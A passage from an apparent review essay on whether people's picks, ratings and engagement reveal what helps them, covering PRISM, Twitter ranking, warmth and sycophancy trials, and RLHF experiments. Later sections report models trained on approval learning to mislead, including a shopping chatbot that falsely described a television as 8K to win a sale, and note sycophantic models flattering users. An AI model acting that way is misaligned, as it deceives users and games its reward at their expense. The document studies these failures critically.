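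Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that current training methods fail to identify what people want, because models still make things up despite this clear demand for accuracy. That does not follow, because a developer can know that people want accurate answers and still not know how to build a model that always gives them. Their evidence about the different meanings of truthfulness is a better argument against relying on one reward model, because in that case the developer would not know which answer to prefer.

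In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up experiment, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants about two years later. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%. When participants reread what they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, though seeing their own words probably encouraged them to agree. Nearly half edited what they had written, but most of the edits were small. Overall, what people want from an assistant in general seems fairly stable.

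The follow-up also tested whether a developer could use such information. Each participant compared four versions of Llama, Meta's open model, without knowing which was which:

- In 32% of trials they preferred the first answer from a version trained on PRISM ratings and adjusted to their own.
- In 28% they preferred a version trained on everyone's ratings together.
- In 22% they preferred the ordinary model.
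- In 18% they preferred a version whose instructions described them.

For some participants the description contained only demographic facts, and for others it was a profile that GPT-4o had written from their stated wishes, past conversations and ratings. Models given either kind of description did badly, largely because they wrote shorter answers. Once the researchers adjusted for length, the disadvantage in people's choices and rankings was no longer significant. The experiment shows that putting people's wishes in a model's instructions is not enough to make people prefer its answers, but it doesn't show that the wishes were wrong.

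A language model that graded the conversations also rated the versions trained on ratings as more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Among answers of equal length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. Many of these people had written that they wanted the truth. Some may have wanted both truth and flattery, and the survey did not require them to say which mattered more when an answer could not offer both.

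### Tweets people react to and tweets they want

Social media platforms have long treated attention as a sign of what users want. In early 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it, or linger on it, among other reactions. Like preference comparisons, this approach infers what people want to see from what they do in the moment, but someone who replies angrily to a tweet has not picked it over another.

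*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested that inference on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed, which show what people get from their own choices of whom to follow. Users saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

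The tweets Twitter selected expressed more anger than the newest tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). Users felt worse about the other political side after reading them (0.17). Overall, users said they wanted Twitter's selection very slightly more than the newest tweets (0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less than the newest political tweets (0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, so the ranking that increased time spent also selected political tweets that users said they wanted less.

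Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets. This stated-preference feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Compared with Twitter's feed, it did not significantly change how users felt about either side.

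Asking people what they want can therefore produce a more comfortable feed that exposes them to fewer opposing views. The researchers could reduce this problem by choosing the less hostile tweet whenever tweets tied, which happened often because there were only three possible scores. This greatly reduced attacks on the other side without showing readers more from their own side. But it adds the researchers' judgment that hostility is bad to what users said.

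The researchers built the simulated feed from users' stated wishes, so it was bound to score well on them, and the comparison can't show that users would be happier with it. The feed also drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A real platform could look for polite tweets from the other political side, which some users might have welcomed. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally, and their feelings just after reading a tweet may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

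### When longer use means lower benefit

People can spend more time on a site they like less if they don't fully decide how long to stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who finishes a bowl of crisps without thinking. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would move it. The paper's mathematical model gives each user an impulsive self, who reacts to whatever comes next, and a reflective self, who plans ahead. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones.

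Suppose Maria opens an app that plays short videos. While she still wants to watch, each video is worth v to her on average, and whatever else she could do with the time is worth W. After each video, she still wants more with probability q. Otherwise she is done, and further videos are worth nothing to her. Her reflective self would then close the app, but after each video there is also a probability p that her impulsive self starts the next one before she has considered whether to stop.

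On average she watches 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants and p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. Each wanted video gains her v − W, and each unwanted one costs her W, so her average net benefit from a visit is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The table takes v as 1.5 and W as 1, and compares three ways the company could change the app.

| Version of the app | q | p | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Total | Net benefit |
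|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More satisfying videos | 0.83 | 0.50 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.67 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Much harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

The second and third versions both raise the average visit from six videos to seven. One makes Maria better off and the other takes away two thirds of her original benefit, but a company that only counts videos cannot tell them apart. The average visit to the last version would leave her worse off. Her reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, so she deletes it. The company sees use rise with each change and then drop to zero.

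Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants to make users happy but misreads their behaviour. Their model doesn't imply that longer use is usually bad, since the second version is a real improvement. The company needs more information to tell which kind of change it has made, and even a small survey might provide it.

The model assumes that the reflective self knows best, which is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed an observer needs. This assumption calls for caution because reflection can correct overeating at a party without changing a prejudice. In the study by Milli and colleagues, users had time to think when they turned down tweets from the other political side, so their preference for their own side was apparently not just an impulse.

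### Interviews about the values behind an answer

Surveys usually accept a person's first answer. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to look beyond first answers in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They had a language model interview a representative sample of about 500 Americans on how an assistant should respond to three deliberately divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion.

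After the participant gives an opinion, the interviewer asks what she would pay attention to if she were making a choice like this well, and keeps asking until her answers describe something she cares about for its own sake. Suppose Maria says that an assistant should support people who want to quit their jobs. Asked about a time when someone supported her well, she describes a friend who asked awkward questions about money and then helped her with the decision she made. The interviewer writes a short card listing what she pays attention to, such as facts she has been avoiding and whether the decision remains hers, and Maria approves it or asks for changes. Her original opinion would have favoured answer A, but the card seems to favour B.

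The next step links values to one another. Participants read short stories about a person who used to act on one value in a situation and now acts on another, and they judge whether the person has become wiser. For example, someone who valued encouragement might come to value honest questions because she now sees them as a better way to encourage a friend. If enough participants agree that this is wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second for that situation. The network is called a moral graph, and the values with the most support from these arrows become the targets for an assistant.

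Two people who disagree about abortion could in principle agree on such an arrow, but a vote on the right answer would never reveal that agreement. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman report that the values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked near the top, although nobody had given them extra weight. About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and about 89% considered the final graph fair, including people whose own value had not come first.

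These results are encouraging for a method of collecting values, but they provide little evidence about whether assistants would improve. The researchers did not train a model on the graph, so participants never judged one. People can also find a process fair and still dislike the advice it produces.

### The case for richer descriptions of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the general argument for collecting this kind of data. They object to preferences mainly because a ranking can come from any motive. If someone ranks her career above her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or afraid of what her parents will say.

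Deciding which choices to discard as mistakes requires outside judgment, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies. Edelman and colleagues point out that even choosing which comparisons to show people requires some idea of what matters. To find out whether a person values integrity, a researcher has to ask about cases where telling the truth would be unkind or keeping a promise would mean giving something up, and must understand integrity to know that these are the relevant cases.

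They are nearly as critical of writing values down as plain text, as AI companies do when they give models a list of principles. A sentence such as "respect free speech" may be a considered value or a slogan, and the text doesn't show how to apply it to a new case. They want "thick models of value", which record what a person cares about, why, and how it connects to their other values. If a user asks about health, an assistant with such a model might find that she wants the energy to enjoy her life, rather than assume that she wants to live as long as possible.

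The reasons would help most when people disagree. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another may want limits because some speech endangers people. Rankings show only that the groups disagree, whereas the reasons give them something to discuss. Reasons should also carry over to new situations better than rankings do. If Maria wants frank advice about money because she tends to avoid the subject, an assistant can guess that she might want the same about a medical appointment she keeps postponing.

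Edelman and colleagues want these models to separate values such as love and responsibility from passing tastes and addictions. This could be called paternalistic, although they say their approach limits only the form a value can take, much as grammar limits the form of sentences but not what people can say. Their examples suggest that the line will not always be easy to draw, because a devoted fan may regard as a serious value what others call a fad.

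The paper's larger weakness is its practical evidence. It claims that people already use thick models in AI alignment and cites early work as proof that they are viable, but its own comparison of approaches describes them as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman are also among its principal contributors, so the paper is not independent support for the moral graph. The argument that preferences leave out reasons is convincing, but experiments are still needed to test whether a model trained on reasons would give Maria better advice than one trained on her picks.

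### Testing what people say

People may give answers that make them look good. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers. In PRISM, almost everyone rated factual answers as very important, and few people would want to tell a researcher otherwise. A standard check is to let respondents hide their individual answers. Researchers give half of a sample a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "I like it when an assistant praises me", and ask people only how many they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. Comparing that with the share who agree when asked directly would show how much people hold back.

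An answer that describes a person's ideal can still be true. If Maria would like to be someone who can take frank advice, her answer is evidence of what she wants on reflection, though it is a poor predictor of what she will click.

People also give up nothing when they say what they want. PRISM participants could move every slider to the top, and 37 of them gave all seven qualities the same score. A developer who has to trade safety against creativity learns little from a person who wants as much as possible of both. A fixed budget of points, like the one Whitfill and Slocum suggested for labelers, would be more useful. But the same objection applies to most preference comparisons, which also don't require people to give anything up. In the PRISM follow-up, participants named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each model. The model with the highest bid also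 had the highest rating in 72% of cases. What participants said matched signs of attention, such as which model they wrote to first, only 30% to 39% of the time. With four models, about 25% would agree by chance. Neither kind of evidence is obviously the right standard for judging the other.

The wording of a question can influence people's answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that many PRISM participants distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, and they argue that a choice between two answers cannot capture this distinction. But participants had been specifically asked how a model should adapt to different contexts, with professional help and storytelling as examples, and some would probably not have mentioned it otherwise. The replies were also short and quick, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call them "top of mind". The order of the slider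 questions, which was random, had little effect on the scores. Chen and colleagues found that a question's position changed its average score by at most 1.4 points.

The claim that 49% of people want truthfulness depends somewhat on who sorted the written replies by value. When a second person independently sorted a tenth of them, the two people agreed only moderately (0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The first person had also seen a language model's attempt before finishing her own, and thought it had made her more alert to one of the categories.

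The dependence is greater in the values interviews, where a language model asks the questions and writes the card. Participants can reject the card, but this may be a weak safeguard. Given the unnoticed swaps in *Aligning to Illusions*, a participant might well approve a fluent description of a value she never quite held. A better test would have several interviewers, using different models and questions, talk to the same people on different days. If Maria's cards were roughly the same each time, they would be much stronger evidence of what she values.

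Finally, a developer has to turn what people say into something a model can learn from, and telling a reward model whose views to favour does not reliably work. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared scores from seven public reward models with answers to opinion surveys. The models differed a good deal in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same social groups best. Adding a description of a group to the prompt did not remove these biases.

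A developer could instead use Maria's card to label answers. A person or another model would read answers A and B and choose the one that better fits what she said she attends to. This is still a preference comparison, and the labeler could still misjudge the answers. But the developer would know which standard the label refers to, and could ask Maria separately which answer she likes more. The pairs on which the two labels differ would be the most useful to study, because training on her picks for those pairs would work against what she said she wanted.

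## Randomised trials that follow users after the choice

Maria's pick and her card both record what she thought before she had seen the results of any advice. To find out how advice affects people, researchers can assign them to different assistants at random and keep asking them questions afterwards. Suppose researchers randomly assign 200 people in Maria's position, 100 to an assistant that answers in the style of A and 100 to one that answers in the style of B. If 20 people in the first group and 8 in the second miss a rent payment within three months, the style of advice probably caused the difference, because chance alone decided who got which assistant.

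Let Y(A) be how well a person's life goes later if she uses the first assistant, and Y(B) the same for the second. Maria's pick at best reflects her guess about which is greater, and she may not be thinking about consequences at all. A trial estimates the average of Y(A) − Y(B) across all participants. It can't measure the difference for Maria, because she uses only one of the assistants, and the average can be zero even when half the participants gain and half lose.

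### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking, the pleasure a person gets from something, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may enjoy cigarettes less each year and still crave them. Someone who returns to an assistant every day could be doing so out of either liking or wanting.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether the two diverge when people talk to a friendly AI. They trained a set of numbers that could be added to the internal calculations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. Adding them made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user. Subtracting them made it formal and distant. The researchers could vary the strength, λ, in small steps.

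The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults who matched the UK population by age, gender and race. Each talked to one of five randomly assigned versions, from λ = −1 to λ = 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed emotional and personal matters, and half debated UK policy. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions. The table compares the warmer versions (λ above 0) with the more reserved ones (λ below 0) in the month-long trial.

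| Rating out of 100 | Warmer minus reserved, on average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | The lead of the warmer versions shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | The difference did not change significantly |
| Sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 points a week overall, slightly faster for warmer versions |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 points a week overall, slightly faster for warmer versions |

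A comparison at the first session would have correctly shown that people found the warmer versions more engaging, but overstated how long the lead would stay that large. Ratings of the warmer versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the reserved versions rose by 0.19. More than half of the narrowing came from the rise in ratings of the reserved versions, which a first-session comparison could not have captured. Overstating the lead can distort training even when the versions are ranked correctly.

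Kirk and colleagues' main evidence of wanting is separation distress, the sadness people felt when conversations ended. They measured it with one question, and most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model but also finish a paid study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Sadness rose for every version of the model, so only the slightly faster rise for the warmer ones (0.61 points a week for each unit of λ, p = 0.045) can be attributed to warmth. The trial is much better evidence that warmth makes people sadder when conversations end than that this effect grows over a month.

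The researchers also looked for signs of wanting in participants' behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could leave immediately or stay, without extra pay, to say goodbye to the model. The 44% who said goodbye had reported much more sadness than those who left immediately. But overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warmer versions, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest one.

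Liking and wanting both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% came to like the model more but want it less. The remaining 23% came to want it more but like it less, which the paper treats as a sign of dependency. The warmer versions increased this last group by about 4 percentage points, or one extra person for every 23 who used them. These categories depend only on the direction of each trend, so the 23% includes people whose liking barely fell.

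Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth of λ = 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as λ = 0.28.

### Four weeks of warmth and well-being

People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warmer version than after talking to a reserved one (2.5 points out of 100), but this benefit shrank over the month. On standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general well-being, the difference at the end was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which rules out all but very small average effects. The difference in loneliness and social connection was 0.04 standard deviations, which was also not significant.

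These results show that warmth brought no measurable benefit. Kirk and colleagues also conclude that four weeks of AI use had no discernible benefit, but the evidence for this is weaker. Everyone in the month-long trial used some version of the model, so the researchers had to compare them with the single-session group, and people had not been randomly assigned to the two studies. In that comparison, people who spent the month discussing politics had slightly better emotional health than the single-session group. People who discussed their emotions did not, and they ended the month 0.06 standard deviations below those who discussed politics. Topics were assigned at random, so the conversations probably caused this very small difference between the two topic groups.

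A month with a warmer version also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. A single session had no significant effect on this a month later. Use therefore seems to have changed what people wanted, so a comparison after a month of use would partly reflect a preference the assistant had helped create.

In a small preliminary study, the researchers asked people what they would pay for a month's access to a version of the model, up to £30. They did not ask this in the main trial, so we don't know whether willingness to pay would have fallen along with enjoyment or risen along with sadness at stopping.

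### Support from assistants and from friends

Warmth also made the model more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users more often in automated tests. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied agreement more directly in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, which reports five experiments with 3,075 US adults. They compared a version of GPT-4o that affirmed the user's views with a neutral version that offered several perspectives.

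In the first experiment, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important different kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from an AI system. In the second, 391 people discussed a problem with one of the two versions and rated the support they received. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Kind of support | Valued more from a close person than from AI | Sycophantic version rated above neutral |
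|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty about what to do | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information and new perspectives | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

The sycophantic version was therefore better at giving the support that people mainly wanted from friends and family, but no better at giving information. In a third experiment, with 592 people, talking to it made participants expect that feeling understood by someone they would normally confide in would take slightly more effort (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26).

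The fourth experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants had twelve conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or used no assistant for the study. Those with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood by it, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral one. They also came 0.37 points closer, on a seven-point scale, to treating it as the equal of friends and family when they wanted advice.

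The sycophantic group's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. If satisfaction follows a bell curve in both groups, a random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people.

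Ibrahim and colleagues think people judge their friends by a higher standard once they have an assistant that understands them without their having to make an effort. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. The result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers randomised which assistant people used, not the size of the gap. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, they tested whether sycophantic answers make people blame others more and found no such effect after one conversation.

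The satisfaction result needs some caution. The researchers had planned to examine it but not as one of their four main outcomes. Of those four, only the preference for advice from AI over advice from people changed. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly in how understood they felt by other people, how willing they were to admit they might be wrong, or how favourably they compared themselves with others. The satisfaction question was also in the weekly surveys, which people with no assistant did not take, so part of the difference could have come from the neutral version making people more satisfied.

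The conversation topics were also unusual. Participants chose from 16 prompts about situations in which they were considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Affirmation is most likely to be harmful in such cases, so the effects on people who use an assistant for recipes and spreadsheets are probably smaller.

### Picking the assistant that understood them

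In the fifth experiment, 500 people discussed a personal problem with all three versions, without knowing which was which, and then said which they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was the choice of 54.6%, compared with a third if the choices had been evenly split.

Those who picked it were much more likely than others to say that their choice had understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging version to say that it had been the easiest to talk to. They were not significantly more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging version more often said that their choice had given the most objective advice. A developer who assumed that people choose the most useful advice would have misinterpreted even an accurate record of these choices.

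Different people took part in this experiment and the three-week trial, so the two results together do not show that people choose an assistant that leaves them less satisfied. The 45.4% who picked another version may be the people whose satisfaction the sycophantic version would reduce most, or those who picked the sycophantic version may get more from it than the average participant. The three-week trial found that the effects on its main outcomes did not depend on the strength of people's social networks, how agreeable they were, or their trust in AI advice, but it did not record which version each person would have chosen.

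### Better ratings and fewer apologies

An answer can also affect people who have no part in rating it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this in three experiments on conflicts between people, with 2,405 participants. In two, participants imagined being someone whom online forum users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people talked with a sycophantic or critical model about a real conflict from their own past.

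In the third experiment, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But they felt more in the right about the conflict, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The imagined conflicts produced larger effects. In an exploratory analysis of letters written to the other person, 50% of participants in the sycophantic condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% in the critical condition.

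Participants rated the reply more highly when told that a human had written it, but this did not change how much the reply affected their judgment of the conflict. Many described the sycophantic model as objective, fair or honest. People who sincerely try to reward honesty may therefore still favour an answer that merely agrees with them.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise rather than approval making them less willing. They tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. The study by Ibrahim and colleagues is better in this respect because it included a neutral version, although it tested different outcomes.

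Fewer apologies are not always a bad thing either. In the imagined conflicts, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think that an apology was due. In the real ones, nobody had heard the other side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, soon after the conversation, so we don't know how many friendships suffered. If Maria quarrels with her sister and an assistant persuades her that she did nothing wrong, she may be pleased with the advice and lose the one person who would have lent her the rent. The advice would also affect her sister, who doesn't get to rate it.

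### Trials that found benefits

Other trials have found that talking to an AI system can help. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 university students to a conversational AI programme for psychological support, group therapy or a waiting list. After twelve weeks, and again three months later, the AI group reported larger reductions in anxiety and larger gains in well-being and life satisfaction than both other groups. It also reported less depression than the waiting-list group. The follow-up was longer than in Kirk's or Ibrahim's trials. However, the programme was designed for psychological support, whereas the warmer versions of Llama were not. The trial is therefore good evidence that the programme helps, but little evidence that people's picks would lead to one like it.

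The findings are mixed for companions, which offer friendship more than treatment. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness, including over periods of a week. This helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain the relief. In another trial, daily texting with a random human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had briefly met in person beforehand. The review also cites a six-week study in which college students who used a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not get the app.

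There is too little evidence to tell whether AI agents reduce loneliness in older adults. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 participants in total. On average, loneliness fell by 0.67 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be a large benefit or a large harm.

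### Whether feeling understood is a need

The people who picked the sycophantic version because they felt understood may have been choosing something they needed. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) treats relatedness, which means feeling connected, cared for and socially significant, as a basic need. A person who never feels this way is probably harmed, which meets Wiggins's definition of a need. If so, feeling understood is a real benefit and not just a pleasant addition to useful advice. On a bad evening, Maria might need someone to take her side before she can think about rent.

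But people can feel understood by a model that does not understand them. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes empathy, which includes grasping another person's situation, from sycophancy, which can imitate empathy by agreeing and echoing feelings. The trials provide some evidence that people do not easily tell the two apart. In the three-week trial, participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic version, although the researchers erased its memory after every conversation. In Kirk's trial, among participants whose model had no memory, those with warmer versions rated them 13 points higher on a 100-point scale for remembering previous conversations.

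If Maria only needs to feel understood, an assistant can meet that need without knowing anything about her. If she also needs someone who knows her and will act on that knowledge, feeling understood may keep her from noticing that she has no one who does. Her sister, for example, can lend her money or notice that she has stopped answering the phone. Feeling understood can also make advice seem more credible than it is. *Characterizing the spiral*, which examines delusions associated with AI use, suggests that this feeling may draw people into a belief regardless of what the belief is.

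We could test whether feeling understood meets a need by seeing whether people who feel more understood do better. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warmer versions raised perceived understanding by ten points but did not detectably reduce loneliness. This counts against the idea that the feeling alone meets an unmet need in most people. It doesn't rule out a benefit for isolated people, because a sample of the general population includes many who already have someone to talk to and so may have little to gain.

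Isolated people may also face the greatest risk. *Self-Expansion Through AI* notes that companions can make isolated users feel heard, but that heavy, emotionally dependent use can displace human contact and worsen loneliness, especially among people with little human support. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) likewise links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being through less human interaction, although such a link is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk and Summerfield argue that AI systems should respect psychological needs while balancing immediate well-being against long-term autonomy and human relationships. This allows that the comfort people get from an assistant is a real good even when it has drawbacks.

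The harms measured so far are small. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that even small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users. That is true if the effects last, but their trial ended after three weeks. Over a longer period, people might get used to sycophantic answers or become even less satisfied. The review *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* reasonably separates risks that researchers have observed, such as emotional reliance among some heavy users, from risks inferred from companies' incentives, which it treats as hypotheses to test.

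Self-reports are also hard to interpret, because a person may rate her friendships lower when they have got worse or when her standards have risen, as standards seem to have done among Arena voters. If only her standards have changed, she enjoys her friendships less but still has friends who would help her. Losing those friends would be much more serious. Researchers cannot tell these losses apart from a satisfaction score, and they cannot tell from a score for well-being over four weeks whether someone will have anybody to call in a crisis.

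A trial could better test whether people pick the assistant they need by recruiting people who have nobody to confide in. Researchers would first record whether each person picks a sycophantic assistant or another one, then assign the two assistants at random. A year later, they would find out who has a friend to turn to and who can pay the rent. If, among people who picked the sycophantic assistant, those assigned to it did better than those assigned to the other one, that group's picks would be good evidence of what they needed.

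## Experiments that train models on immediate approval

The trials compared assistants that researchers had already built. When a developer trains an assistant on people's picks, it shifts towards whatever earns more picks. Even if Maria's picks almost always matched what is good for her, training on them could still produce an assistant that serves her badly.

### How a small gap grows

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once people target it.

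Suppose an untrained assistant writes three kinds of answer. Half are dull and score 0 for both approval and benefit. Another 49% are good and score 1 for both. The last 1% are misleading and score 1.5 for approval but −1 for benefit, because acting on them does harm. Approval therefore equals benefit in 99% of answers. The table applies the earlier formula for ideal training, with approval as the score r. A smaller λ penalizes drift less, so training changes the assistant more.

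| λ | Misleading answers | Average approval | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 1.38 | −0.50 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 1.50 | −1.00 |

Light training helps because it mostly replaces dull answers with good ones. Once few dull answers remain, approval can rise further only if misleading answers replace good ones. A developer who tracked only approval would see steady improvement from each row of the table to the next.

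*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) cites several studies in which training against a reward model at first improved results and then made them worse. In the simplest version of this problem, the reward model gives high scores to answers that people dislike, and a developer can catch the mistake by showing people the answers. That check fails if people approve of answers that harm them.

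### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that people's approval of an answer can differ from its quality because its tone affects how accurate they think it is. They had models answer requests in an assertive or a cautious tone, asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors, and checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The crowdworkers missed more errors in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but by the researchers' count the cautious answers contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

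Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores from a separate group. Some of this correlation may arise because being good can make an answer sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues trained no models, but they found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a rival model at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the two models' training also differed in other ways.

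In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, and had people judge the work before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for an answer or ten for a program, and earned more when they judged correctly. After training, they approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one question-answering experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. For wrong programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

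These effects are large, but there are serious doubts about the training that produced them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. Evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers, so it still shows that a model can make errors that people miss even when paid to find them, but it is now weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a model.

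### Shopping with a chatbot

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) measured approval and benefit separately throughout training. In its main task, a customer wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. The assistant sees a table with the price and eight features of each product, though sometimes a feature is left unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about the rest. Two other tasks replace the products with restaurants and online courses.

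After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or leaves. The utility score is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product fails her requirement. If the product is suitable, the score is

utility = price of the cheapest suitable product / price she paid

If she pays $500 when a suitable product costs $400, her score is 400/500, or 0.8. The score slightly overrates expensive purchases, since paying $4,000 for the same product would still give 0.1, which is higher than the score for buying nothing.

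A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer during training. It read conversations with two stores' chatbots and picked the store whose service it found more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons for each task and used them to train two smaller models. The simulated customer judged the service either straight after the conversation (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the product met its requirement (hindsight feedback). The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

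| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback, with a reward model | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Immediate feedback, directly on comparisons | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Hindsight feedback, with a reward model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight feedback, directly on comparisons | 0.35 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate feedback went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. Only an unsuitable purchase has a utility below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that did not meet their requirement. Satisfaction also rose while utility fell in the restaurant and course tasks.

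In one conversation, a customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The table listed two 8K televisions, at $1,438 and $1,860, and a third television at $1,010 with no resolution specified. The model trained on immediate feedback described the third as 8K, and the customer bought it. The model trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 television.

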